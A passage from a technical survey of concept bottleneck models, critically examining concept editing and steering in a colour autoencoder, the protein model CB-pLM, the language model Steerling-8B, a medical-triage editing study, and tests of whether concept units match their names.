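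Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, give an example small enough to follow exactly. Their network compresses a colour, given as amounts of red, green and blue, into a code of four numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the colour from the code. The network scales every code to length 1, so all codes lie on a sphere. During training, a loss pulled the codes of about 83 labelled examples of red, out of 96,064 training examples, towards (1, 0, 0, 0). Suppressing red in this network works like a concept edit, although the network is not a full CBM because only the chosen concepts have an assigned place in the code.

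Suppression subtracts the part of a code that points towards red. A warm colour with the code (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) becomes (0, 0.6, 0, 0). The new code has length 0.6, so it lies inside the sphere, where no code lay during training. Pure red becomes (0, 0, 0, 0), which gives the decoder no information about the colour, so its output depends only on its own constant terms. Fraser and Wielopolski assumed that this output would be a medium grey, which would give an average squared error of

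[(1 − 0.5)² + (0 − 0.5)² + (0 − 0.5)²] / 3 = 0.25

The actual output was a dark grey with an error of 0.284. Black would have given an error of 0.33, so the error alone is weak evidence of the shade. Lime and purple, whose codes are at right angles to red's, did not change. For the other colours, the error grew with the square of their similarity to red.

The edit removed red and kept the unrelated colours. The output was still a valid colour, partly because the decoder's default happened to be grey. A decoder for faces or sentences may have no harmless default. Fraser and Wielopolski acknowledge that relying on the decoder's constant terms limits how far the method generalises.

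They also describe an edit that keeps the code on the sphere by rotating it away from red instead of deleting part of it. Capping the red component at 0.5 changes (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) to (0.5, 0.87, 0, 0), which still has length 1, and the decoder produces a nearby colour that is less red. To stay in the familiar range, the edit has to replace red with something else. Similarly, suppressing "all black" in a bird's wing makes sense only once someone chooses another colour.

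Deleting the weights for the first number in the code has a different effect, because the network then scales the code to length 1. The code stays on the sphere, but red turns into an essentially arbitrary colour. Fraser and Wielopolski measured an error of 0.33, the same as the expected error for a random colour. The deletion also ruined cyan, the opposite of red, which lay at the other end of the same axis. They fixed this by training a second network that kept other colours off that axis.

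These results come from the most selective of the best models among 60 training runs. Suppression worked about equally well in every run. Similarity to red explained an average of 95% of the variation in error, with a standard deviation of two points. Deletion was less reliable even in the second network, where the average was 86% and the standard deviation was 15 points.

In a further experiment, they suppressed two dimensions that together held all the hues. Every colour became a shade of grey, while black, grey and white stayed the same. Removing more of the code didn't make the output meaningless, because the removed part held only hue.

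It is unclear whether any of this carries over to language models. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, a later account of the work, describes two obstacles. A suppressed concept might return through connections that skip the edited layer or through earlier words in the text. Assigning places to many concepts at once might make training harder and reduce accuracy.

### Stronger and repeated edits

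*Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design* (Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) cites an extreme edit to Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model. Researchers set an internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its maximum activation, and the model identified itself as the bridge. The edit made the concept appear in the output, but it also changed parts that had nothing to do with bridges.

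Ismail and colleagues' protein model, CB-pLM, fills in missing amino acids. It has 718 concepts and, like their image generators, an unknown part with an orthogonality loss. A program can calculate fourteen of the concepts from the finished sequence. Aromaticity, for example, is the share of three particular amino acids. Calculating these concepts avoids a weakness of the image and text experiments, which rely on a classifier to judge whether a concept is present.

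An edit masks the 5% of amino acids that most oppose the desired change, sets the concept to its minimum or maximum value, and has the model fill in the masked positions. At least 95% of the protein therefore stays the same.

Ismail and colleagues raised each property in the 10,000 proteins with the lowest values and lowered it in the 10,000 with the highest. Nearly all the edits moved the property in the intended direction, and the average change was three times that of two other models that take concept values as inputs. They assumed that 50% of edits would succeed by chance, which is probably too low, because replacing part of an extreme protein tends to make it more average whatever the concept value. The comparison with the other models is more informative, especially since one of them chose its masked positions in the same way. CB-pLM's success rate was over 15% higher than that of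 either model.

The researchers checked whether the edited proteins were still plausible by using the probability that a separate language model gave to each sequence, which they call naturalness. They report that single edits preserved naturalness. This is more direct evidence about edited outputs than the FID and perplexity scores above.

They also varied the size of the edit in two ways:

- **Repeating the edit** three times, each time starting from the previous result, moved the property further with every round. This can replace up to about 15% of the protein. The naturalness results that they describe are for a single round, so they don't settle whether quality falls by the third.
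- **Masking 25%** of the protein instead of 5% left CB-pLM well ahead of the other models. That lead doesn't show how much quality CB-pLM itself lost.

In one test, researchers edited a protein's tendency to repel water and then its electric charge. Both properties changed in the intended direction in 94% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance. If edits succeed independently, that implies a success rate of about 97% for each edit, and ten edits would all succeed only about 74% of the time. This extrapolation is rough because some pairs of concepts conflict and others support each other.

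After editing one property, Ismail and colleagues recalculated all 14. The side effects resembled the correlations in natural proteins. Some were unavoidable. The property "helix fraction" counts six amino acids, including all three aromatic ones, so replacing other amino acids with aromatic ones usually raises both helix fraction and aromaticity. Keeping the rest of an output the same therefore can't mean keeping every other concept fixed. But two properties can be correlated in nature even if one can be changed without the other, so side effects that resemble natural correlations don't prove that an edit changed only what it had to.

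The strictest test of coherence was to make siltuximab, an approved antibody drug, repel water less while changing at most five amino acids. CB-pLM came second to a model built only for that goal. The researchers also predicted the three-dimensional structures of the new versions, and CB-pLM's designs were among those that changed the antibody's surface properties least. All of these results are computer predictions.

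CB-pLM's final layer is linear, so a user can sometimes tell from its weights that an edit won't work. Ismail and colleagues deliberately trained a faulty version in which the weights for aromaticity were almost zero, and editing aromaticity had no effect. Large weights are weaker evidence that an edit will work because, as the researchers acknowledge, information about a concept can remain in the unknown part.

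## Steerling-8B, a language model with a built-in concept layer

Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model from the company Guide Labs, has 33,732 named concepts, such as "academic and commercial publishing". CB-LLM, the text generator in the previous section, had at most 14. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe how they trained Steerling-8B with a concept layer from the start, instead of adding one to a finished model.

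Steerling-8B is a diffusion model. It starts with a block of 64 blank positions and fills in one per step, beginning where its prediction is most confident, whereas most language models write from left to right. At each step, it scores every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary for every blank position. Concepts affect the text through these scores.

The concept names come from Atlas, the company's labelling system. A language model tagged passages from 6.6 million documents, the company grouped the tags into concepts, and a smaller model then labelled all the training data. A label shows only that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, usually 150 to 256 tokens long. Training therefore compares each label with the probability that the concept is present on at least one token. For example, activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 on three tokens give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64 for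 the passage. The labels can't show whether the model activated the concept on the right token.

### From concepts to word scores

For each position, the network's 32 layers produce a hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers. The concept layer writes it as a sum of three parts:

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, is the sum of kᵢKᵢ over the known concepts, where kᵢ is concept i's activation, between 0 and 1, and Kᵢ is a vector the model has learned for that concept. The second part, û, is the same kind of sum over 101,196 discovered concepts, for which the training data has no labels. The residual ε is what remains, h − k̂ − û. In a classifier, û and ε would be called side channels.

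A linear layer then computes the score of each word y from its weight vector W_y:

score of y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

As in a classifier with a linear head, one can therefore list each known concept's contribution to a word, which here is kᵢ times Kᵢ·W_y. The list is short because the finished model uses at most 32 known and 128 discovered concepts per position.

Suppose "journal" has a score of 8.0. The known concept "publishing" contributes 1.2, other known concepts 0.3, discovered concepts 5.5 and the residual 1.0. Setting "publishing" to 0 lowers the score to 6.8, which we can calculate without running the model again.

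But this works only if the residual keeps its old value. If the software recalculated it after the edit, the residual would grow by the amount the edit removed, and the score would stay at 8.0. In an unedited model that keeps its residual, the three parts always add up to h, so the final layer receives the same numbers and produces the same output as it would without a concept layer.

Madsen and colleagues randomly dropped parts of the residual during training so that the model would rely on it less. The drop rate was 10% in the main training run and 30% later. They also replaced predicted concept activations with the labels part of the time.

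*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) reported that the concept layer reduced accuracy only slightly in an earlier version with no residual. Madsen and colleagues, however, found a large loss of accuracy when they removed the residual from a smaller test model. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a text continues, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%, where guessing gives 25%. The results may differ because the newer design saves memory by confining all the discovered concepts to 256 dimensions, which leaves more for the residual to carry.

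Madsen and colleagues measure how much the model relies on its concepts with a score called concept contribution:

(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

Concept contribution averaged 0.876 after the second stage of training. The formula counts discovered concepts as well as known ones, so a model could get the same score without using its known concepts at all. In the "journal" example, concept contribution is 7.0/8.0 = 0.875, but known concepts account for only 1.5/8.0, or 19%, of the word score.

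### Steering towards a concept

Guide Labs' method for steering text towards a concept acts before the concept layer, instead of overwriting an activation in it. It takes the concept's vector, scales it to length 1, and adds it to the hidden state of every blank position, at every layer from a chosen layer onwards:

e_c = K_c / ‖K_c‖

h ← h + γ·e_c

The strength γ depends on the concept, because the same push changes word scores much more for some concepts than for others. The method finds the word whose score the direction raises most and sets γ so that this rise equals a fixed target τ:

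γ = τ / max_y (e_c·W_y)

Suppose a push of strength 1 towards "publishing" raises the score of "journal" by 0.8 and "editor" by 0.5, and lowers "breakpoints" by 0.4. With τ = 4, γ is 4/0.8 = 5, and the three scores change by +4, +2.5 and −2. If another concept's direction raised the score of its top word by only 0.2, γ would be 20, which moves the hidden state four times as far. Concepts with a weak link to the vocabulary therefore get the largest push, and probably the greatest risk of moving the hidden state outside its range in training.

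These numbers are for a single push fed directly into the final layer. The method repeats the push at several layers, and each later layer transforms the result, so the actual change in score can be much larger or smaller than τ. The formula makes concepts roughly comparable, but it doesn't predict the effect of steering.

To steer towards several concepts, the method adds up their vectors and scales the sum to length 1. A concept with a longer vector dominates the sum unless the vectors are first scaled to equal length. Suppose ten concepts have unrelated directions, equally long vectors and separate vocabularies. Each one's share of the combined direction is 1/√10, or 0.32, so the best word's score rises only 0.32 times as much as it would for one concept. Setting γ by the same rule would compensate by making the push 3.2 times as strong. Each concept would then have its full effect on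 the words, but the hidden state would move 3.2 times as far.

Nguyen (2026) explains in *Steering Interpretable Language Models* that the method changes only blank positions because the model is trained to fill in blanks and makes its predictions there. The push also fades by itself as the blanks fill up, which helps keep the text readable.

### Suppressing a concept

The simplest way to suppress a concept is to subtract its direction from the word scores, but this also promotes unrelated words. In the example, subtracting the "publishing" direction with a strength of 5 lowers "journal" by 4 and "editor" by 2.5, but raises "breakpoints" by 2 because the direction has a negative value for that word. This increase multiplies the odds of "breakpoints" against an unaffected word by e², or about 7.4. Madsen and colleagues found that plain subtraction of their own publishing concept boosted "problem"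 and "breakpoints".

Their method therefore lowers only the words that the direction would raise:

new score of y = old score − s · max(0, e_c·W_y)

With s = 5, "journal" and "editor" fall as before and "breakpoints" does not change. The method also pushes the hidden states in the opposite direction (a negative γ). The formula does not stop this push from raising "breakpoints" again wherever the push reaches the final layer unchanged.

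The formula also acts after the concept layer, regardless of whether the concept is active. It lowers the score of "journal" by the same amount in a sentence about a publisher and in one about a teenager's diary. In this respect it is more like a list of discouraged words than an edit to a concept. The model could still discuss publishing in words that the concept's direction doesn't favour.

In February 2026, Nguyen described a form of suppression closer to the standard edit, which removes a concept's contribution in the concept layer itself. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) applied such edits to harmful requests. One method suppressed the concepts active during a harmful answer. The other recorded the concept activations for the sentence "I cannot help with that" and imposed them on the model's response to a harmful prompt. These methods cut the share of prompts that led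 to harmful answers from 80% to 29%.

A drop of that size shows that the concept layer can strongly affect the output. It is weaker evidence about what single concepts mean, because imposing a whole pattern of activations can produce a refusal regardless of what the concepts are named. The test prompts all came from harmful categories, so the result also doesn't show how often the same edits would block a harmless request. Guide Labs calls this an initial evaluation and acknowledges that it has only begun to test the method's reliability.

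### The company's steering scores

Madsen and colleagues tested steering on 72 randomly chosen concepts. For each concept, the model wrote 128 tokens from a fixed prompt, and another language model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, gave the text two scores from 0 to 2. A concept score of 0 means that the concept is absent, 1 that the evidence for it is weak or indirect, and 2 that it is clearly present. A quality score of 0 means that the text is unreadable, 1 that it is understandable but awkward, and 2 that it is fluent. They compared the steered text with two baselines, unsteered text and text from a prompt that named and described the concept.

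In the first results, about a third of the concepts never became active, no matter how strongly the method pushed them. The researchers attributed this to the main training run, in which the model was never trained with an added concept direction.

They addressed it in mid-training, a second stage of 150 billion tokens. Early in that stage, they inserted four short phases that used about 400 million tokens, with concept labels on single tokens instead of whole passages. In these phases, the software added a concept's direction wherever the label applied, and training minimised two extra losses:

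- **Respond:** −ln k_c, which is low when the concept becomes active at that position.
- **Express:** −ln P_c, where P_c is the total probability of a list of words that are unusually common in passages about the concept. If those words have a probability of 0.1 between them, the loss is 2.3, and at 0.5 it is 0.7.

The table gives the scores for the main checkpoints and for two shorter test runs of 10 billion tokens. Both test runs started from the pretrained model and differed only in the steering phases.

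| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, unsteered | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained, concept in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Pretrained, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Short run without steering phases, steered | 1.208 | 0.989 | 1.088 |
| Short run with steering phases, steered | 1.244 | 1.139 | 1.189 |
| Mid-trained, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

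The harmonic mean, 2/(1/concept + 1/quality), is low if either score is low. Unsteered text almost never contained the concept, so steering clearly makes it appear, but the typical result is modest. A concept score of 1.247 is closer to "weak or indirect" than to "clearly present", and a quality score of 1.064 means the text is understandable but has noticeable faults.

Mid-training raised both scores, but the short runs suggest that the steering phases weren't the main reason for the better concept score. Further training without them raised it from 1.072 to 1.208, and the phases added only 0.036. They raised quality more, from 0.989 to 1.139. The full mid-training run ended with lower quality than the short one. It used a different mix of data and continued for much longer after the steering phases, and either could be the cause. With 72 concepts and no margins of error, some of these differences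 may be due to chance.

The pretrained model had a higher harmonic mean when the prompt named the concept (1.156) than even the mid-trained model had with steering (1.148). Mid-training would probably have improved the prompted text too, so comparing both methods on the mid-trained model may favour prompting more than the table does. But the grader also checked whether the text followed naturally from the prompt, which puts steering at a disadvantage because it has to turn a prompt about something else towards the concept.

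Averages can also hide a trade-off within single texts. If one text scores 2 for the concept and 0 for quality, and another scores 0 and 2, both averages are 1 and so is their harmonic mean, although neither text is useful. Madsen and colleagues therefore also calculated the harmonic mean for each text before averaging. This score rose from 0.843 to 0.963 with mid-training. The 0.963 is lower than 1.148, as it must be if some texts did well on one score at the expense of the other.

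The choice of grader makes the concept score less independent than it looks. In the company's tests, the same Mistral model had been the most reliable at tagging passages for Atlas, the first step towards the concept names. A grader that applies a concept name the way the labelling system does will tend to agree with that system. The "express" loss also makes the score less independent, because it rewards a concept's typical words, and a text full of those words is likely to score well.

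Nguyen's earlier test in February used a larger sample of 100 concepts, with 20 prompts for each. Steering raised the concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered quality from 1.633 to 1.371. Unsteered text scored 1.633 for quality in February but 1.108 in the later paper, so the prompts or other conditions must have differed a great deal. The rise in the steered concept score from 0.783 to 1.247 is therefore not a reliable measure of progress over those six months.

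Neither set of scores shows how many concepts a user can force before the text stops making sense. Nguyen demonstrates steering with several concepts at once, but the averages are for one concept at a time. There is also only one result for each model, so the scores don't show how quality changes as the steering gets stronger.

### Overwriting concepts in medical triage

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested whether editing concepts could correct Steerling-8B's mistakes in detecting medical hazards. The model read a patient's message or case description and had to say whether it contained a hazard that needed action, such as a drug interaction or an overdose. The main test used 200 cases written by a physician, of which 132 contained a hazard. A program searched the model's answers for phrases such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". By this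 measure, the unedited model detected 47 of the hazards and missed 85.

The researchers then overwrote 20 concept activations at every position and generation step. They chose the concepts whose average activation differed most between detected and missed hazards, leaving out the case being edited. They tried five values from 0 to 1, plus the 95th percentile for successful detections. As a control, they overwrote randomly chosen concepts.

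| Edit | Missed hazards fixed (of 85) | Correct detections broken (of 47) | Hazards detected afterwards (of 132) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 | 25 | 39 |
| Hazard concepts set to a high typical value | 19 | 24 | 42 |
| Random concepts set to 0 | 26 | 29 | 44 |

The model detected fewer hazards after each of the three edits. Editing the hazard concepts did no better than editing random ones (p = 0.84). Of the five fixed values, 0 gave the best result, the opposite of what one would expect if the concepts represented hazards. Basu and colleagues conclude that the edits disturbed the model's writing in general and didn't correct the cause of its mistakes.

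Setting random concepts to 0, as the random control does, should change almost nothing. The average concept activation in these cases was 0.000126, so twenty random concepts have a combined activation of about 0.0025, compared with about 1 for the twenty hazard concepts. The random edit therefore removed roughly 400 times less activation, yet it changed more answers (55, compared with 42 for the hazard edit).

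Random variation in the answers could explain this. Basu and colleagues generated the original answers at a temperature of 1, so the software drew words at random according to their probabilities. They describe switching to a deterministic method only for experiments on another model. They fixed the random seed, but once an edit changes one word, the rest of the answer can change too.

If every hazard had the same 47 in 132 chance of detection each time, asking again without any edit would fix about 30 of the 85 misses and break about 30 of the 47 detections. The random edit fixed 26 and broke 29. Real cases differ in difficulty, so asking again would probably change fewer answers than this estimate. Even so, breaking over half of the correct detections while fixing a fifth of the misses isn't necessarily a sign of damage. The percentages differ so much mainly because the model started with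 fewer detections than misses.

Experiments on the other model, Qwen 2.5 7B, give weak support to the same conclusion. When Qwen generated text deterministically, adding a random direction to its hidden states changed 14 of 144 answers (10%), whereas setting random concepts to 0 in Steerling-8B changed 42% of answers. The support is weak because the models and edits differ. Rerunning the unedited Steerling-8B with several seeds would settle the question by showing how often its answers change without an edit.

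The unedited model also barely distinguished hazards from harmless cases. Across all 400 cases, including 200 real patient messages, it raised the alarm for 35% of the hazards and 30% of the harmless cases. As Nguyen notes, the Steerling-8B that Guide Labs released in February was a base model, with no training in following instructions. The chosen concepts had nearly the same average activation in detected hazards (0.053) as in missed ones (0.051), so changing these values is unlikely to correct the model's failures.

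Basu and colleagues attribute the weak effect to sparsity, since 99.92% of concept activations were below 0.01. But sparsity is expected in a library this large, because no patient's message covers thousands of topics. The remaining 0.08% of the 33,732 concepts is about 27 per case, close to the 32 that the design allows at each position. A few active concepts could still have a large effect on the text.

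The researchers also describe the library as medical, although the concepts in Atlas came from web pages, computer code, mathematics and academic writing. A general library may have no concept that matches "this patient needs urgent help". Because they chose the twenty hazard concepts by activation rather than by name, some may have had little to do with medicine. The study is therefore a poor test of whether concepts have the effects their names imply.

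Finally, Basu and colleagues overwrote activations in the concept layer, while Guide Labs recommends steering by pushing the hidden states at several layers before it. The study's closest equivalent was on Qwen, where they added a direction that separated detected from missed hazards. At the highest strength, this fixed 19 of 79 misses and broke only 4 of 65 correct detections. Such steering might also work better in Steerling-8B, but the study didn't test it.

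In this test, overwriting activations gave users no reliable way to correct the model, even though it seems the obvious way to edit a concept layer. But because the results were noisy and the starting model was weak, the test can't show that the concepts have no effect.

### Whether the model only looks interpretable

Rewarding any model for matching concept labels may only teach it to look interpretable. The model could activate "publishing" on every passage about publishing, because training rewards that, without using that concept to generate its text.

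The linear path is the best answer to this objection. Steerling-8B uses the activation for "publishing" to calculate the word scores. Its contribution to the score for "journal" is exactly the amount by which that score would fall if someone removed the activation and changed nothing else. A separate classifier that detects topics in an ordinary model's hidden states can't guarantee this, because the model may never use the information the classifier finds.

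However, the exactness comes from the residual, which makes up any difference between the concepts and the hidden state. If every concept vector were replaced with a random one, the three parts would still add up to h, but the list of contributions would be meaningless. Madsen and colleagues note that the breakdown is exact but practically uninformative if the residual accounts for most of the prediction, so they penalise the residual and report concept contribution.

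The formula also doesn't show whether the concepts' names are accurate, because a linear final layer doesn't prevent leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that carries hidden information about gender. The formula would still correctly predict the effect of editing that concept.

The concept vectors provide better evidence for the names. For a sample of concepts, the researchers listed the words whose scores each vector raises most, and a language model rated from 1 to 5 how well those words fitted the concept's name. The average rating was 3.73 before mid-training and 3.77 after it. No loss in the main training run directly linked concept vectors to particular words, so this agreement is a real finding. It shows that the vectors usually favour suitable words, but not that the activations rise only where the concept is present.

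An experiment with a smaller model suggests that leakage matters in practice. When training replaced predicted activations with the labels at least half of the time, the rating reached about 3.7. When training phased the labels out completely, the rating stalled near 2.6, while accuracy stayed the same. Leakage through the activations, as in jointly trained classifiers, likely explains the lower rating. Mid-training also phased the labels out, but the rating did not drop, perhaps because the vectors had already settled.

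Later training can also weaken the separation between known concepts and the side channel of discovered concepts. Madsen and colleagues measure the overlap between the two with a score that is lower when they are more independent. The score fell from 1.907 to 1.546 in mid-training, then rose to 2.863 when they trained the model to follow instructions. More overlap makes the discovered concepts more likely to counteract an edit to a known one.

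The linear path's guarantee covers only one kind of edit, changing an activation in the concept layer while everything else stays fixed. It predicts the change in word scores at a single step only, because once the model fills a blank with a different word, it recalculates every concept for the remaining blanks. The guarantee doesn't cover steering, because the push passes through nonlinear layers before it reaches the concepts. The company's steering scores therefore have to be judged without support from the exact formula.

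## Testing whether a concept means what its name says

With a linear head, editing any unit with a non-zero weight changes the output scores, whatever the unit is called. The unit may still not represent the concept it is named after, because nothing in the architecture guarantees that it does.

The model's own numbers can't show that a concept means what its name says. Testing this requires outside information about the concept, such as a person's labels or a photograph with the relevant part hidden. That information can mislead, because it may reveal the right answer or contain the same mistakes as the training labels.

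### Shuffling the labels

The ImageNet experiment described in the first section raised the activations of the concepts marked as present in each image. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* also reports the same edit with shuffled labels, which tests whether the choice of concepts mattered. Each image kept the same number of marks, but a mark for "handle" might now raise the unit for "feathers". The figures for shuffled labels are averages over five shuffles.

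| Dataset | No edit | Correct labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 81.74% | 87.06% | 81.08% |
| Birds | 76.46% | 83.16% | 53.54% |

The gain depends on matching each mark to the right unit. Shuffling did far more damage on the birds than on ImageNet, probably because almost any bird attribute is evidence for some other species. On ImageNet, the shuffled marks are probably spread over concepts from many unrelated classes, so no single wrong class gains much.

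But even a detector that ignored the image might pass this test. For the training images, the detector searched only for concepts listed for the image's own class. Suppose the image shows a strainer, and the strainer list is "mesh", "handle" and "metal bowl". If the detector marked some of these at random, the edit would still raise only strainer concepts and push the model towards the right answer. Shuffling moves the marks to concepts such as "feathers" and "wheels", which removes the hint about the class along with the meaning. If the detector also searched only the correct class's list for the test images, the comparison can't show whether accuracy rose because the concepts were in the picture or because they were on that list.

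Another experiment in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* suggests how strong the hint can be. Deleting every concept that wasn't on the list for the image's own class, regardless of what the detector had found, raised accuracy from 81.91% to 86.46%. This 4.6-point gain is close to the 5.3 points from raising the marked concepts.

The hint doesn't help every model. The model that gained 4.6 points was trained to treat all concepts outside the class's list as absent. Another model, trained with a loss that ignored those concepts, fell from 81.44% to 80.86% after the same deletion. The tests with correct and shuffled labels used the first kind of training.

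That kind of training can also change what a unit means. People who checked a sample of highly active concepts from outside the class's list judged 72.9% of them to be visible in the image, though training had counted them all as absent. A unit named "wheels" would then learn to respond to wheels only on kinds of object whose lists mention them. The researchers now recommend leaving such concepts out of the loss.

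A better control would mark as many concepts as the detector found, but choose them at random from the true class's list. If accuracy rose just as much, the detector's findings would have added nothing.

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) reports an edit that gives a more obvious hint. Its design replaces the concept layer with text. A vision-language model writes several captions for each photograph, a program replaces any class names with neutral words such as "the object", and a text classifier predicts the class from the captions.

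To test edits, the researchers inserted a phrase typical of the true class into every caption for the test images from the 20 classes with the most errors. Accuracy on these images rose by 12.2 percentage points for flowers, 13.0 for small photographs in 100 classes, and 13.8 for birds. This edit requires already knowing the right answer, and the phrase is added whether or not the photograph shows what it describes.

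The test is also partly circular, because Cagliyan and colleagues ranked phrases by how much the class's score fell when they masked the phrase in training captions. Inserting a high-ranking phrase into other captions should therefore raise the same classifier's score for that class, whatever the words mean. The result shows that the phrases affect the output, which is easier to show than that they do so because of their meaning. To test the meaning as well, someone who didn't know the class could add only details that are visible in the photograph but missing from the caption.

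### Hiding the part of the image that shows the concept

Input tests change the image and check whether the unit's activation changes as expected. If a unit stands for tail colour, hiding the tail should affect its activation, but hiding the beak should not. In 2021, Margeloiu and colleagues found signs that concept predictors don't rely on the named part of the bird. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measured the extent of this problem in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024).

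The test measured the average change in each concept's activation, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the region showing that concept was blacked out. It then measured the change when the regions of unrelated concepts were blacked out instead. The everyday scenes in the table contain objects such as bowls and spoons, and each concept is the presence of one object.

| Model and images | Change with own region hidden | Change with another region hidden |
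|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM, artificial shapes | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Standard CBM, everyday scenes | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Standard CBM, birds | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Label-free CBM, birds | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Concept embedding model, birds | 0.035 | 0.034 |

Each artificial picture has a square or a triangle at each fixed position, and the shape at one position gives no information about the others. The model passes the test on these pictures. A predictor that used only the correct position and gave the same answer whenever the shape there was hidden would score exactly 0.5, because squares and triangles are equally common.

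On the bird images, the model's concept predictions hardly depend on which part is hidden. In one example, the predicted tail colour didn't change when the tail was blacked out. Raman and colleagues explain that the model infers the tail colour from the head and body. The shared species labels encourage this, because a model that recognises the species from the head can predict the tail colour correctly without using the tail.

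They also prove that this shortcut can be very accurate. Suppose that s facts about other concepts each predict the tail colour with a probability of at least 1 − α, and that each fact holds for at least a share β of the images. If the model knows those other concepts perfectly, it can predict the tail colour from them alone with an error of at most

α + (1 − β)ˢ

For five such facts, with α = 0.05 and β = 0.5, the bound is 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08. The second term is the chance that none of the facts holds, if they are independent. A concept predictor could therefore be right 92% of the time without using the part of the image that its name refers to, so high concept accuracy on ordinary test images is weak evidence that a unit represents the concept it is named after.

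A person would also guess that a crow with a hidden tail has a black one, and such a guess is harmless on typical birds. But if a bird has an unusual tail, the model may predict the usual colour for the species, and an expert reading the concepts would think that the model had detected that colour in the image. Black patches also make a photograph look unnatural, so some of the change in activation may come from the patch itself rather than the loss of the tail. Repainting the tail in another colour would be a stricter test, because the unit for the new colour should then become active.

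Raman and colleagues also searched for the most damaging change to the pixels outside a concept's region. On the artificial shapes, such changes moved the activation by at least 0.4 on average, and by the maximum of 1 in a seven-layer network. But the same network did very well when they hid the shapes, so the worst-case search is better evidence of how easily the network can be fooled than of what its units normally respond to.

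A concept unit can pass these tests and still leak information. For example, a tail-colour unit that looks only at the tail may give slightly different values for two species with the same tail colour. Failing the tests doesn't imply leakage either. A unit that outputs only 0 or 1 has little room for hidden information, but it may still get the tail colour from the bird's head.

More varied training data seems to help. Raman and colleagues measured the largest difference in a concept's activation between real images with the same true value for that concept. The difference shrank as they trained on more combinations of concepts. With half of the available combinations, it was 0.06 on the artificial shapes and 0.14 on the photographs. However, this measure also counts ordinary mistakes, since a wrong prediction produces a large difference whichever part of the image the predictor used.

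### Wrong concept labels in training

A unit can also fail to match its name because the training labels were wrong. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues flipped a random share of the training concept labels before training a CBM. They then measured concept alignment, a score for how well the model's internal representations match the true concepts. The table shows the results on the bird data.

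| | Correct labels | 40% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Concept alignment | 84.3% | 58.4% |
| Concept accuracy | 96.5% | 85.4% |
| Task accuracy | 74.3% | 4.0% |
| Task accuracy after correcting every concept | 99.8% | 53.1% |

A concept accuracy of 85.4% is less impressive than it sounds, because always answering "absent" would be right at least three-quarters of the time. Flipping labels does the most damage to the "present" labels of rare concepts. If 5% of the birds have a concept and 10% of the labels are flipped, 4.5% of all images keep a correct "present" label and 9.5% get a false one, so two-thirds of the "present" labels are wrong. If 40% of the labels are flipped, 93% of the "present" labels are wrong. In the experiment, flipping only 10% of the labels lowered task accuracy by 16.6 points.

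The last row of the table shows that the head is damaged too, since the concept predictor has no effect once every concept is set to its true value. For one species of sparrow, the weights of informative concepts such as "grey back" shrank almost to zero, while the weights of unrelated ones grew. Even with every concept corrected, this model was less accurate than the model with clean labels was before any correction.

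The damage was also uneven, with about 23% of the concepts losing more accuracy than the average concept did. Park and colleagues found that for 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the largest weights were all in this group. Average concept accuracy therefore understates how far the most heavily weighted concepts have drifted from their names. Training the model to be less sensitive to small changes in its parameters helped only a little, raising task accuracy from 50.4% to 54.2% when 20% of labels were flipped.

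Random flips only roughly imitate real labelling mistakes, which can be systematic. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* reports a human check in which about 9% of the detector's "present" marks were wrong. The detector also accepted 99.6% of true phrases, such as "dog jumping to catch a frisbee", and 97.0% of false phrases that kept the same objects, such as "dog resting beside a frisbee". A unit trained on these marks would probably learn to respond to a dog and a frisbee together, whatever the dog was doing. Checking the unit against more marks from the same detector would not reveal the problem.

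### Units that respond to a concept but don't produce it

A quick way to check a concept's name is to look at the images that activate its unit most. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* did this for 60 bird concepts by showing the language model GPT-4o each concept's name, a group of top-activating images and a group of random images, without labeling the groups. The top-activating images matched the name 66.7% of the time, compared with 30.8% for the random ones. GPT-4o picked the right group for 77% of the concepts, against 50% by chance. The names appear to have some basis, but many are doubtful.

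This check covers only what activates a unit, which may not match the unit's effect on the rest of the model. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) measured both in a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another network's activations into many units, only a few of which are active at a time. The autoencoder learns these units without concept labels, and researchers name them afterwards.

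Write v for the original activations, z for the units and v̂ for the activations rebuilt from them. The autoencoder computes

z = σ(E(v − b)) and v̂ = Dz + b

where b is a constant and σ keeps only the strongest units. The matrix E determines when each unit becomes active, and D determines what the unit adds to v̂. Because these are separate sets of weights, a unit can become active on pictures of one thing and push the output towards another.

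Kulkarni and colleagues scored 65,536 units in an autoencoder trained on CLIP's image encoder.

- **Interpretability** measures how well a unit's activations match a word. For each word on a list, CLIP scores how well it fits each image in a large set. The word whose scores best match the unit's activations over those images becomes the unit's name, and the strength of the match is the interpretability score.
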